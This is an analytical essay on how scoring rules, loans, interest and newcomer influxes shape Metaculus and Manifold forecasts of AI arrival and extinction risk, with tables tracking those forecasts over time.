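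The published aggregate only weakly limits how much weight strategic entries could have held. The Community Prediction was 1% in October 2025, ten times the minimum, so entries at the minimum must have held less than half of the weight. A smaller share could still lower the median, but only if it came from people whose true beliefs were above the median. For example, if strategic entries held a fifth of the weight and came from the most worried forecasters, replacing them with those forecasters' true beliefs would raise the aggregate to what is now the 70th percentile. If the same forecasters really believed 0.5%, the correction wouldn't change the median.

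The strategy could also make an influx of newcomers look like growing concern. If veterans know the strategy and newcomers don't, the newcomers will enter higher numbers even if both groups have the same beliefs. There is no public count of strategic entries by length of membership, so this possibility still needs to be checked.

The reply is much less convincing for shorter questions, as its writer acknowledged. will_aldred's question on extinction within five years of artificial general intelligence closes in 2036, and if humanity survives until then, most of its forecasters should still be alive. The writer suggested treating the strategy as a kind of defection that people should feel bad about, but worried that discussing it publicly would teach more people to use it.

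Metaculus relies on a similar norm when it encourages forecasters to state their true beliefs on extinction questions. That request may well be enough for many people when a question resolves in 2100, because they would gain less than a thousandth of a point by misstating their beliefs. It is less likely to be enough when a question resolves in 2036, because the gain is larger.

### What Sempere and Lawsen proved, and what Metaculus changed

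Sempere and Lawsen's strongest result concerns Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, which both used an improper scoring rule. These sites used the Brier score, where lower is better, and averaged it only over the time before a question resolved. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. A forecaster who enters p for the first two weeks and zero afterwards has an expected score of

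0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

This is lowest when p is about 74%, so someone who believes 10% should enter about 74%. Metaculus already avoided this problem in 2021 by counting the time after an early resolution as zero. The terminology is confusing because Metaculus uses "score truncation" to mean what the paper calls not truncating the participation rate.

Other results in the paper applied at least partly to Metaculus. Sempere and Lawsen proved that when a site scores people relative to each other with the Brier score, someone who knows nothing about a question does better by copying the average forecast than by skipping the question, because the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters' average score. They argued that copying makes aggregates slow to respond to new information. One of the two, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that copying the site's median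 on every question could lift someone into the top 100 within months. *Mantic Monday*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, similarly criticized the old Metaculus points for rewarding quick guesses on many questions. Aguirre replied that the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions.

Hiding the Community Prediction from early forecasters reduces copying, but on the extinction question the hidden period probably lasted only a day, in 2017. Everyone since then has been able to see the number. Because recent forecasts carry so much weight, newcomers who copy 1% would keep the aggregate at 1%, even if some longtime members had become more worried.

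Sempere and Lawsen also used simulations to show how prizes distort forecasts. In a contest with five questions and 30 other entrants, a perfectly informed forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by answering honestly and 17.3% of the time by distorting two answers. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided prize money in proportion to the square of each entrant's total Peer score, so winnings no longer drop sharply below third place. It considers this rule essentially proper if a tournament has enough questions. But Metaculus no longer pays prizes below $50, which gives an entrant just short of that amount a reason to gamble, and it still awards medals by rank, to the top 5%.

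The paper proved that people who want a good average Brier score should skip difficult questions. A forecaster averaging 0.09, for example, should answer only when the probability is below 10% or above 90%. Metaculus introduced the Peer score in 2023 and credited Sempere with the idea behind it. It acknowledged at the time that ranking people by their average Peer score might also discourage them from answering some questions. It has since weighted that average by how long each forecast stood, which partly fixes the problem.

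Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the top ten Metaculus forecasters had commented on between 0.7% and 21% of the questions they answered. Metaculus began awarding medals for comments in November 2023, which gives people an incentive to share their reasoning, but in a cash tournament they can still gain by keeping quiet.

The 2023 overhaul did not change the basic incentive on extinction questions. The old Metaculus points were also a proper logarithmic score, and if forecasters can be scored only when humanity survives, the lowest allowed probability earns the best score under both systems. The overhaul is therefore a poor explanation for any change in the extinction forecast around that time.

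The changes also did not help the CSET-Foretell user who expected to lose interest before a question resolved No. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters sooner by asking them to predict other forecasters' answers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this method in *Reciprocal Scoring*.

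## How play-money prices behave on distant questions

Metaculus forecasters must wait until 2100 to be scored on a 2100 question, but Manifold traders can sell their shares at any time and perhaps profit sooner. This matters a lot on extinction questions, because traders who bet their beliefs and hold until the question resolves have almost nothing to gain. One example is James Dillard's market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100, which Accrue listed at 14% in mid-2026.

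### What a No bet earns

When the market is at 14%, 100 No shares cost 86 mana and pay 100 mana if humanity survives to 2100. Even for someone certain to win, the profit is 14 mana over about 74 years, or 0.2% a year. Manifold charges its paying members 0.03% a day for a margin loan, or about 11.6% a year. If a member borrowed the 86 mana, the interest would exceed the bet's profit in less than 17 months.

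Traders who already have the mana don't need to borrow, but they could use it in other markets. At 5% a year, 86 mana would grow to about 3,100 by 2100. A trader who could earn that return would buy No only if 100 shares cost less than 3 mana, which means a Yes price above 97%.

Good traders can earn far more than 5%. In a comment on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), one very active trader reported making about 4,000 mana a month on a net worth of 121,000, or roughly 40% a year. That trader used borrowed mana, so the same bets would have earned less without loans.

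### Who stays out

Suppose a trader believes an event has probability q, and a market on that event resolves in T years. The Yes price is p. The trader can earn a yearly return r elsewhere, so each mana they keep out of the market grows to g = (1 + r)^T by the time it resolves. We assume for now that winners can collect their payout whether the market resolves Yes or No.

A Yes share is worth buying if q > pg. A No share is worth buying if 1 − q > (1 − p)g. The trader therefore stays out whenever

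1 − (1 − p)g ≤ q ≤ pg

The gap between the two limits is g − 1, the total return the trader could earn elsewhere, so it widens with both time and interest. The table shows which beliefs keep a trader out of the market at a price of 14%, for three returns elsewhere.

| Time to resolution | 1% a year | 5% a year | 11.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13.1% to 14.1% | 9.7% to 14.7% | 4.0% to 15.6% |
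| 3 years | 11.4% to 14.4% | 0.4% to 16.2% | 0% to 19.4% |
| 10 years | 5.0% to 15.5% | 0% to 22.8% | 0% to 41.8% |
| 73.5 years | 0% to 29.1% | Any belief | Any belief |

A trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere could raise their estimate on a ten-year market from 1% to 20% without trading, so the price would not reflect the change.

The range of beliefs at which a trader does nothing also extends further below the price than above it. At a price of about 14%, with one year to go and an alternative that returns 5%, someone who believes 10% does nothing, while someone who believes 15% buys Yes. No shares cost about six times as much as Yes shares, so buying one means giving up about six times as much return elsewhere. On an ordinary question with a low price, opportunity cost therefore tends to leave the price too high.

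*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, written in 2024 by a developer of the rival site PlayMoney, describes a Manifold market that had given AI a 30% chance of wiping out humanity before 2030. A trader sure that this wouldn't happen could have earned nearly 6% a year in mana by betting No, but would have had little reason to make that bet if they were making 40% elsewhere.

### Winnings that nobody can collect

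Holders of Yes shares in an extinction market can't collect if they are right. This changes the calculation for No as well. Suppose a trader cares only about how much mana they have in 2100. If humanity is extinct, it makes no difference whether they bought No or kept their mana for other bets. They should compare the two only in the case where humanity survives, and then No is the better choice if

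p > 1 − 1/g

The trader's decision no longer depends on their belief q. If other bets earned nothing, every such trader should buy No at any price above zero, even if they think extinction is likely, and the price would fall towards zero. If other bets earned 5%, they should buy No only when the price is above 97%. At any price between zero and 97%, neither side would be worth buying and holding.

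The uncollectable payoff therefore pushes the price down, while opportunity cost removes traders' reason to make the trades that would lower it. These two effects don't show whether 14% is above or below what traders believe, because the price could stay there whether they believed 3% or 30%.

### Betting on what others will think

People still trade the 2100 market. Accrue lists 4.2 million beside it, probably the trading volume in mana, compared with 197,000 for Dillard's market on the 2026 basketball championship. Some traders may just enjoy making a statement about AI, while others can hope to sell their shares before the market resolves.

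The same formula covers traders who plan to sell, if q is the price they expect when they sell and T is the time until then. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere and plans to sell in a year should buy Yes if they expect a price above 14.7%, and No if they expect one below 9.7%. Their own view of extinction matters only if they think it will affect the price. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 2% but expects the market to stay at 14% has no reason to buy No.

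*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* compares long-term prediction markets to "stonks", a Manifold name for markets that never resolve, where traders can reliably profit only by predicting what other traders will do. The economist John Maynard Keynes similarly compared the stock market to a beauty contest in which people win by picking the faces that everyone else will pick.

Trading on future opinion can still bring information into the price. If evidence about AI eventually persuades people, somebody who understands it early can buy before they do. But the same trade also works for someone who expects an influx of frightened newcomers. Yes shares bought at 14 and sold at 20 return 43%, whether or not the later buyers are well informed. In that case, a trader who isn't worried about AI may push the price up before the newcomers arrive.

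### An experiment with simulated traders

Antweiler (2012) showed that opportunity cost drives traders out of distant markets and pulls prices towards 50%. The effect on prices may be smaller than this theory suggests, at least over shorter periods. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) used 400 simulated markets to measure it.

Each market had ten traders, all played by the language model GPT-5.2, with $10,000 each. The event's true probability was either 5% or 95%. Each trader privately saw the results of 200 random draws at the true probability, which gave a good but imperfect estimate of it. The traders traded for ten rounds, and could then put their remaining cash into a safe investment earning 4% a year or a risky one averaging 10%. Maresca varied whether the event resolved in four days or two years, and whether positions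 in the market earned interest at the safe rate.

| Resolves in | Interest on positions | Average error of final price | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 74.9% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 16.9% |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74.4% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 61.6% |

The longer wait caused most of the money to leave the market but raised the error by only 0.72 percentage points. An extended version of Antweiler's model had predicted an increase of about 6 points. Paying interest removed roughly 83% of the added error. The effect also depends on how the price is measured. With the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, instead of the last trade, the final-round increase in error was 0.4 points and not statistically significant.

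Earlier evidence from human traders pointed to a larger bias. Maresca cites a 2013 study by Page and Clemen of more than 500,000 transactions on the betting site Intrade. In markets with more than 100 days to run, the study found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points at prices of 20% and 80%. Maresca suggests that some of this bias may reflect real uncertainty about distant events. The simulation avoided this by giving traders equally good information at both horizons.

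The simulation's small error is encouraging for markets on next year's elections, but it is a poor guide to markets on extinction by 2100. All ten simulated traders had seen draws from the same odds, so whoever stayed in the market was likely to hold a belief close to the truth. Beliefs about AI extinction differ far more widely, so if most people stay out, the price depends heavily on which few remain. The simulated traders could also collect their winnings whichever side they bet on, and they waited two years instead of 74.

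Two real-money markets already pay interest on open positions. Kalshi began in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, and by February 2026 their rates were 3.25% and 4%. Polymarket says it does this to "keep long-term pricing accurate". At 4%, a No position worth $86 would earn about $3.44 a year, many times what the bet itself earns. That return is comparable to a savings account's, but lower than what a good trader could earn on other bets. Interest depends on the position's current value, so someone who buys contracts for $500 earns interest on only $250 if the price halves.

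### Manifold's loans

Manifold has mostly tried to solve the problem with loans instead. By May 2022, it had already experimented with lending users mana for bets (Congdon, *Manifold Markets*, 2022). That August, it introduced loans that returned part of a bet's cost to the trader every week, and later made the payments daily. In comments on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026), users recalled that the daily rate had once been 4% and had recently fallen from 1.5% to 1%.

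Manifold stopped offering loans in 2024, when it overhauled its economy. *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) attributed the overhaul to unimpressive growth and revenue, which had led the company to plan a mix of play money and sweepstakes. After loans ended, nothing compensated traders for having their mana tied up until a distant question resolved. Some users hoped for interest, but in September 2024 traders on *Will Manifold pay interest (on Mana, Shares, and Prize Points)?* gave only a 13% chance that Manifold would start paying it on shares.

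Loans had returned to Manifold by mid-2025, along with some of their risks. According to *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025), one user noticed that prices on Manifold rarely reach 100% even when the outcome is certain, borrowed heavily from the site and other users to exploit this, and lost the borrowed mana.

In January 2026 Manifold replaced free daily loans with margin loans at 0.03% a day and paid 5% annual interest on positions. After complaints, it brought back the free loans and then withdrew the interest. Manifold said that interest was less necessary with free loans available, that users had created fake markets to collect it, and that it generated little excitement for its cost.

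Under the rules in place by April, every user received an interest-free loan each day, worth 1% to 3% of their positions depending on membership. A user could borrow no more than they had paid for a position, and no more than 5% of their equity (the value of their positions minus their debts) on any one market. Users without a higher membership couldn't borrow more than their equity in total. Only paying members could take margin loans.

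Free loans make a No bet on extinction much more attractive. A trader who pays 860 mana for 1,000 No shares and is lent 1% of that amount each day gets it all back within 100 days if the price holds steady, and repays the loan when the market resolves. The bet then ties up mana for months instead of decades. For someone sure that humanity will survive, it beats any alternative earning less than about 4.5% a year, compared with 0.2% without loans.

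The cap on total borrowing weakens this effect. Traders who have reached it can borrow more only as their equity grows or they repay old loans, so tying up mana until 2100 again leaves them less for other bets. Irigi, a Manifold user, argued that a total cap without interest pushes people back towards short-term markets, where they can realise profits sooner.

### Loans or interest?

Just before the January changes, the Manifold user brod argued in *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* that interest would work better than loans, because it compensates people for waiting, while loans only change when payments happen. In the post's main example, someone who values mana 1% less for each day of delay bets 100 mana on a fair coin that resolves in a week. The bet is worth −6.8 mana to them without loans, −6.6 with loans and −0.07 with interest of 1% a day.

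This is correct, but the example understates how much loans help on distant questions. It covers only a week, too short for a 1% daily loan to return much, and its discount rate of 1% a day makes a mana next year worth less than 3% of a mana today. If the coin flip instead resolves in ten years and the trader discounts by 5% a year, the bet is worth about −39 mana without loans and −1.3 with them, as long as the trader stays below the caps.

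*Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) replied that interest compensates traders for the safe return they give up, but not for what good traders could earn on other bets. If every position earns 5%, a trader still prefers an edge that pays off this month to the same edge in 2030. The post favoured using both margin loans and interest. brod had suggested paying higher interest on small accounts, perhaps 30% a year below 10,000 mana and 3% above a million, which would at least help newer traders with the least mana.

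The commenter Ziddletwix thought people in the debate overrated opportunity cost. Ziddletwix wrote that most people aren't very sensitive to small differences in expected value, and that they avoid long questions mainly because they get no feedback and can't be sure Manifold will exist in 2029. Another commenter promised that if Manifold introduced interest, they would open a market called "resolves YES" and put almost their entire balance in it. Manifold's later complaint about fake markets supports the concern that users would exploit interest this way.

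Neither side had good evidence about accuracy. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* had earlier said that loans plausibly improved long-term calibration, but that this hadn't been demonstrated. When a user asked in January for data showing that Manifold's long-term markets were inaccurate, the account that announced the changes replied that "things can always be better!"

### How a new rule can move a price

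The trader who had been making 4,000 mana a month also said they responded to the loss of free loans by raising their minimum edge for a new investment from 1.8% to 4%. Suppose a trader like that believes the risk of extinction is 10%, ignores the collection problem, and measures edge as expected profit divided by cost. They would keep buying No until the price fell to 11.6% under the old threshold, but would stop at 13.5% under the new one. If traders with enough mana followed the same rule, the price could settle almost two points higher without anyone changing their beliefs.

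The trader was also selling existing positions to free up mana. At a price of 14%, No holders have more mana tied up per share than Yes holders, so tighter lending probably forces more selling of No than of Yes, which raises the price. This is one person's account, and they traded mostly American politics, but they did change how they traded for a reason unrelated to the questions.

The 2024 devaluation could have had a similar effect. *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* gives 1 May as the deadline for donating mana. Users with mana in distant markets had to sell their shares before they could donate it, and a wave of selling could have moved prices in either direction. A shift in a Manifold price around April 2024 or January 2026 is therefore weak evidence that traders changed their minds, unless other markets without the same rules also moved.

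### Markets that could pay someone

Some users have tried to design questions that avoid these problems. The simplest fix is to ask about a disaster that leaves survivors. In Manifold's market on when a rogue AI will cause at least a million deaths, traders who bet correctly could hope to collect their winnings whichever date proved right, and they would collect sooner if the disaster came early.

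But a lower death toll makes the question harder to settle. That market excludes incidents where operators ignored known risks, so an AI could kill millions without triggering a payout for those who predicted it. The market also has only eight traders, too few to show much about what people believe.

*Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* proposes estimating the risk of extinction from AI using market prices on smaller AI disasters. The sizes of plagues, wars and financial crises follow a power law, meaning the worst are disproportionately worse than the middling ones. If AI disasters did the same, these prices would imply a probability of extinction. Suppose markets gave a 10% chance of at least a million deaths and 5% for at least ten million. If the probability keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the chance of eight billion deaths is about 0.7%. But the extrapolation is weakest for the scenario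 that worries people most, an AI that sets out to kill everyone, because the death toll wouldn't have to fit a curve drawn from accidents.

The market due to be settled by a poll of experts in 2100 can pay either side if humanity survives, because the experts could give a high or a low answer. Traders still have to wait until 2100, and survivors may judge the danger to have been smaller than it was.

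Kendiukhov lists markets that could resolve much sooner. One is about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI will kill everyone, will say he is more than 50% sure that this will happen within a year. Traders could collect on this market, but they would be betting on what Yudkowsky says. Kendiukhov describes another market on the list as empty and its probabilities as meaningless.

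PlayMoney's developer proposed removing the bet from long-term questions. Forecasters would earn reputation points without tying up currency, and the forecasts of those with better records would count for more. The plan assumes that people who forecast near-term events well are also good at distant ones, which the developer calls only "tentatively true".

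## What platform records show about inflows and shifts

In spring 2022, a Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved six years earlier within weeks, to 2036. Over about a month, the number of forecasters on the question rose from 284 to 354. People who discussed the change at the time asked whether existing forecasters had moved to earlier dates or new forecasters had predicted earlier dates, but none of them had the data to answer.

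This is the clearest influx in the public record, but it happened on a question about when AI will arrive, not about its risks. Records for risk questions are sparser, though a few include both forecasts and forecaster counts at several dates.

### The 2022 jump

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, requires a single system that can, among other things, do the maths part of the SAT (an American college entrance test) and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder one adds a two-hour Turing test, in which people try to identify the machine, and enough robotic skill to assemble a car. The 2022 jump happened on the easier question. One reader warned that its four tasks were already nearly solved, and that a system could pass them all and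 still be unable to automate all human work.

| When | Forecast arrival, easier question | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | about 20 |
| August 2020 | 2032 | no public count |
| October 2021 | 2047 | no public count |
| Spring 2022, before the jump | 2042 | 284 |
| Spring 2022, after the jump | 2036 | 354 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | 747 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | about 1,700 |
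| October 2026 | September 2027 | about 1,800 |

Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. After the jump, the newest 70 forecasts made up a fifth of the total but held about 87% of the weight, if no earlier forecaster updated after them. The newest 25 or so held half. When the question had 298 forecasters, one reader had noticed this effect and calculated that about 18 new forecasts could move the date substantially. Nearly that many had come in within a week.

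Whether newcomers could have caused the whole jump depends on how much weight their forecasts carried. Suppose the published date is a weighted average of the dates people favour, which is only roughly right because each person enters a spread of dates and Metaculus combines the spreads. If everyone counted equally, the 70 newcomers would have had to favour a date about 30 years earlier than everyone else to make the average six years earlier. That date would be around 2012, which had already passed. With 87% of the weight, they needed to favour a date only about seven years earlier than everyone else.

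Seven years is a small disagreement on a question whose forecast had ranged from 2032 to 2050 over the previous two years, so newcomers alone could explain the jump. But a gap that small would be enough only if the 284 earlier forecasters stayed away, and they probably didn't, because news that attracts new people also brings old members back. If 70 of the old members had updated during the same weeks, mixed randomly among the newcomers, the two groups would each have held about 49% of the weight. Newcomers would then have needed to differ from the rest by about 12 years to cause the whole jump, which is possible but less likely.

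The forecast had made bigger moves before. Between August 2020 and October 2021 it moved 15 years later, from 2032 to 2047, and nobody had a good explanation for that either. One reader guessed that forecasters had given up waiting for OpenAI to announce GPT-4, and had then treated Google's PaLM model as its equivalent. Since the forecast can move that far in 14 months, a six-year move the other way isn't strong evidence of a sudden change of mind, whoever caused it.

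The reader who most clearly separated the two explanations thought both would be informative, and equally so in a real-money market. On a forecasting site, the reader said, the shift could "just" be a composition effect. The newcomers might have thought carefully about recent AI papers, or they might have joined a panic. The question paid no money and wouldn't resolve for years, and forecasting an early date could signal that someone belonged to a group that takes AI seriously. The reader did not know what to conclude.

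### Before or after ChatGPT

ChatGPT can't have started the fall in the arrival forecasts, because OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, more than half a year after the jump. It did introduce a huge new audience to AI, which makes it an obvious possible cause of an influx of worried newcomers.

Forecasts on the harder question followed a similar pattern, with dates drifting later through 2021 and then moving sharply earlier. One reader of the plot placed the turning point around December 2021 and was puzzled, because the important models that might have explained it came out in 2022. Another saw one steep drop in early 2022, followed by a slow and noisy decline, and thought the data were too noisy to identify the month. Both readers placed the turning point well before ChatGPT's release.

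The estimated speed of the fall depends on the year in which the trend line starts. A straight line through the whole history fell by 5.5 years per calendar year, and the forecast date would have met the current date in October 2025. A line through the data from 2022 onwards fell by 16 years per calendar year, and the two dates would have met on 31 October 2023. Both projections were badly wrong, as the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI was still November 2030 in late October 2026.

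ChatGPT may have sped up a fall in forecast dates that had already started. On the easier question, the forecast moved roughly 17 years earlier, from 2042 to 2026. About six of those years came off in the spring 2022 jump, and the other ten or so over the following year, both before and after ChatGPT's release. On the harder question, the forecast moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, found the March 2023 figures concerning and wondered whether they were the "fire alarm" for general AI that Yudkowsky had said would never come.

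The Decoder wrote that the community had probably brought the date forward because of recent advances, especially in language models. This is plausible, but the article didn't consider whether growth in the crowd, which it reported had reached 747, had also moved the date. The number of forecasters had more than doubled since the jump, from 354. If all 393 added forecasters came after the 354 and none of the 354 updated, the earlier group would have had about 0.01% of the weight by spring 2023. The forecast date of January 2026 therefore reflected almost entirely what people had entered during the previous year, and nobody outside Metaculus can say how many of those people were new.

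Neither question has a public count for the end of November 2022, so the 393 can't be divided into those who came before ChatGPT and those who came after.

Some evidence suggests that the 2025 shift in forecasts reflected real changes of mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the Metaculus forecast alongside dates given by named people. Across 2025, the Metaculus forecast moved later, as did those of Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Among the people tracked, only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. A change in who was forecasting can't explain the individuals' shifts, because each person revised their own date. These revisions make it more likely that forecasters on Metaculus also changed their minds, although the people tracked are well known and may not resemble the site's members.

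The named forecasters then reversed direction, and everyone in the visualization who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. On the harder question, the Metaculus forecast was February 2033 in June 2026 and had moved 27 months earlier by late October. The page showed "1.9k" forecasters both times, which suggests that existing forecasters revised their predictions. But the rounding could hide nearly 100 newcomers, who would hold up to about 69% of the weight if they forecast last.

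### AI catastrophe from 2022 to 2023

An earlier arrival date isn't the same as a higher risk. The best public before-and-after record of a risk estimate comes from Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote the Ragnarök questions in 2018. He combined them into estimates for each cause of catastrophe, which he published in June 2022 and updated in September 2023.

In this series, a catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and a near-extinction kills at least 95% within 25 years. The AI estimates combine the chance of any catastrophe by 2100, the chance that AI would cause it, and the chance that an AI catastrophe would become a near-extinction.

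| Cause | Catastrophe, June 2022 | Catastrophe, Sept 2023 | Near-extinction, June 2022 | Near-extinction, Sept 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 6.16% | 1.56% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 2.86% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Biotechnology | 2.21% | 1.52% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.51% | 0.62% | none given | none given |
| Climate or geo-engineering | 0.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
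| Nanotechnology | 0.17% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Other | 1.36% | 1.52% | 0.11% | 0.13% |

The forecast chances of an AI catastrophe and of near-extinction from AI both roughly doubled. Almost all of the rise in the near-extinction figure came from the higher chance of a catastrophe. The implied chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, calculated by dividing the near-extinction figure by the catastrophe figure, rose only from 51% to 55%.

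AI's share of the combined catastrophe risk rose from 32% to 49% between the two dates. The forecast risk from nuclear war also rose, but by less, while the risk from biotechnology fell by almost a third and the risks from climate and nanotechnology fell to nearly nothing. General pessimism should have raised the forecasts for all of these causes, since they all depend on the same question about the overall chance of a catastrophe. The change was mostly about AI, which could mean that forecasters had watched AI improve, or that people with a special interest in AI had joined the AI questions.

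Besiroglu's figures make the simplest version of the new-forecaster explanation unlikely. He used the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted people by their track record, typically over hundreds of resolved forecasts. Someone who signed up after trying ChatGPT would have had no such record and so presumably very little influence. An influx like the one in 2022 could have moved the Community Prediction a long way while barely affecting the Metaculus Prediction.

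A newcomer to a question may not be new to the site. A member with an excellent record on elections could have answered the AI questions for the first time in 2023 and been weighted heavily from the first day. Someone who joined in July 2022 and forecast often on short-term questions could have built a good record by September 2023. And if inexperienced newcomers raised the Community Prediction, some veterans may have moved their forecasts toward it.

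The weights given to forecasters could also have changed, because track records shift whenever other questions resolve. A forecaster worried about AI who did well on questions about the war in Ukraine would have gained influence over the AI estimate without updating their forecast. This kind of composition effect can occur even when nobody joins, leaves or changes their mind. It could have pushed the AI figures in either direction, and there is no public breakdown from which to measure its size.

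The series grew from just over 3,000 predictions when Besiroglu first described it to around 5,000 by a later edit, but these totals include updates by people who had already forecast. No public count of forecasters on the AI questions survives from either of his two dates. The track-record weighting is moderately good evidence that experienced members gave higher numbers in 2023 than in 2022, but weaker evidence that individual experienced members raised their own forecasts.

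The two dates also aren't enough to link the rise to ChatGPT. The first comes after the spring 2022 jump in arrival forecasts, and the second comes ten months after ChatGPT's release. Metaculus says its Aggregation Explorer still shows the history of the old track-record aggregate, which could be used to find when in those 15 months the rise happened, but nobody appears to have published this.

### The risk numbers since then

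Metaculus no longer computes the Metaculus Prediction, so Besiroglu's calculation can continue only with the Community Prediction. Their levels aren't comparable, but the Community Prediction has moved in a clear direction since late 2024.

| Ragnarök question | Winter 2024–25 | Autumn 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the population fall by 10% within five years? | 35% (368 forecasters) | 33% to 35% (413) | no reading |
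| If there is a catastrophe, will AI be the cause? | 36.9% (380) | 27% (433) | 25% (468) |
| If there is an AI catastrophe, will it kill 95%? | 45% (241) | no reading | 30% (329) |

The first row starts with the December 2024 reading of Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018). The question on AI as the cause was at 35% in October 2024, when Metaculus listed 368 forecasters. It was slightly higher in February 2025, the date of the table's Metaculus reading, and lower at each later reading.

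Multiplying the winter figures gives a 5.8% chance of near-extinction from AI by 2100. The June 2026 figures give 2.6%, using the previous autumn's 35% for the first question. The implied risk therefore more than halved while the number of forecasters grew. If newcomers explain this change, their forecasts implied less risk than those of existing forecasters, whereas people who worry about composition effects usually expect frightened newcomers to raise risk estimates.

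New forecasters could easily explain the shift. The questions about AI's role and about its death toll each gained 88 forecasters, possibly the same people working through the series. If no earlier forecasters updated after them, the new ones would hold about 89% of the weight in the median on the first question and 94% on the second. Forecasts on AI as the cause also varied widely in February 2025, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%, so a modest change in who had forecast most recently would be enough to lower the median from 36.9% to 25%.

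Automatic withdrawal probably didn't cause the fall. Metaculus announced changes to that feature on 18 June 2025, between the first and last readings. But on the question about AI as the cause, the default limit would keep even a forecast made on opening day in October 2018 active until late November 2026. The question about the death toll opened later, so the default limit had not withdrawn any forecasts from either question by June 2026.

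will_aldred's question about extinction within five years of general AI has readings up to late 2026. It was at 1% with 70 forecasters in October 2024. A year later will_aldred's question had 142 forecasters and 2%, and by late October 2026 it had 168 and was back at 1%. Meanwhile, the expected arrival of general AI had moved more than two years closer between June and October 2026. If a wave of alarmed people had joined, both numbers should have reacted. Instead the arrival date came closer while this extinction forecast ended lower than it had been a year earlier.

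### The surge that left the extinction forecast at 1%

In early 2025 Metaculus had the biggest influx it had ever reported. The Bridgewater contest drew 17,000 registrations from more than 100 countries, over ten times the previous year's total. The contest with Scott Alexander had over 3,000 forecasters, double the previous year's number. Metaculus's first tournament in Portuguese brought in thousands of Brazilians within days. Every day for a week, the site broke its record for either new forecasters or total predictions.

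jzima's extinction question had 1,285 forecasters in January, around the start of this surge, and about 1,800 in October. The forecast was 1% both times. If none of the original 1,285 had updated, the 500 or so newcomers would have held 99.9% of the weight in October, and the forecast would have stayed the same despite an almost complete change in whose predictions counted.

This is good evidence that newcomers don't always raise risk forecasts. Why people join a site probably matters more than how many join. The newcomers of spring 2022 arrived when alarming AI papers were in the news, and they forecast on a question those papers were about. Many of the newcomers of 2025 came for prize contests on politics and economics, and had no particular reason to be more worried about extinction than existing members.

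But some newcomers may have copied the 1% they saw on the page, especially if they had come for a contest on inflation and elections and had no strong view on extinction. The chart looks the same whether newcomers agree with the aggregate or copy it.

A median at a round number is also hard to move, because many people who think extinction is unlikely will enter exactly 1%. If 40% of the weight were at 1%, with 30% below it and 30% above, almost half of the weight at 1% could switch to 10% without changing the median. Metaculus shows other forecasts to a tenth of a percentage point, such as 0.5% and 4.5%, so the round median isn't just a result of how the page displays numbers.

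The question hasn't always been at 1%. Arepo, Grilo and colleagues (2024) recorded it at 2% on 4 March 2024. Two other readings, both from after the results of a 2023 survey of AI experts came out, were 0.3% and 0.5%. The highest of these figures is nearly seven times the lowest. That is a much bigger proportional change than the doubling in Besiroglu's series, but it attracted much less attention because all of the numbers look small. One experienced member thought that one of their own comments had arguably changed the community's estimates on existential risk questions by about 10%. If so, that change came from persuasion, not from new people. In November 2025 jzima's question was still at 1%.

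The surge was also uneven across questions. The number of forecasters on the extinction question grew by about 40% between January and October 2025, perhaps because that question is easier to find. The Ragnarök question on a 10% fall in population gained only 12% between December 2024 and October 2025, and the one on AI as the cause gained 14% between February and October 2025. People routinely compare forecasts on these questions, although the extinction question's crowd changed far more than the other two.

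### Questions that should agree

In early 2025, the Community Predictions in the Ragnarök series implied a 5.8% chance that AI would kill at least 95% of humanity by 2100. The forecast on the extinction question, which covers every cause, was 1%. These figures appear inconsistent because the one limited to AI is almost six times as high.

Most of this gap could come from the definitions. If 95% of people died, about 400 million would survive, whereas extinction means that nobody does. One reader examined an earlier pair of figures, 3.5% for near-extinction and 0.5% for extinction. They are consistent if a near-extinction becomes a full extinction 14% of the time. The reader didn't hold that view, but it isn't contradictory.

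Metaculus forecasters gave a 22% chance that, if the human population falls below 400 million by 2100, humanity will go extinct within 20 years of that fall. Multiplying 5.8% by 22% gives 1.3%, very close to the 1% on the extinction question. The same calculation with the June 2026 figures gives about 0.6%. The 22% comes from only 44 people and covers all causes, and an AI that had killed 95% of humanity might be much more likely than a plague to kill the rest. Even so, the difference in definitions accounts for most of the gap, and what remains is too small to need explaining.

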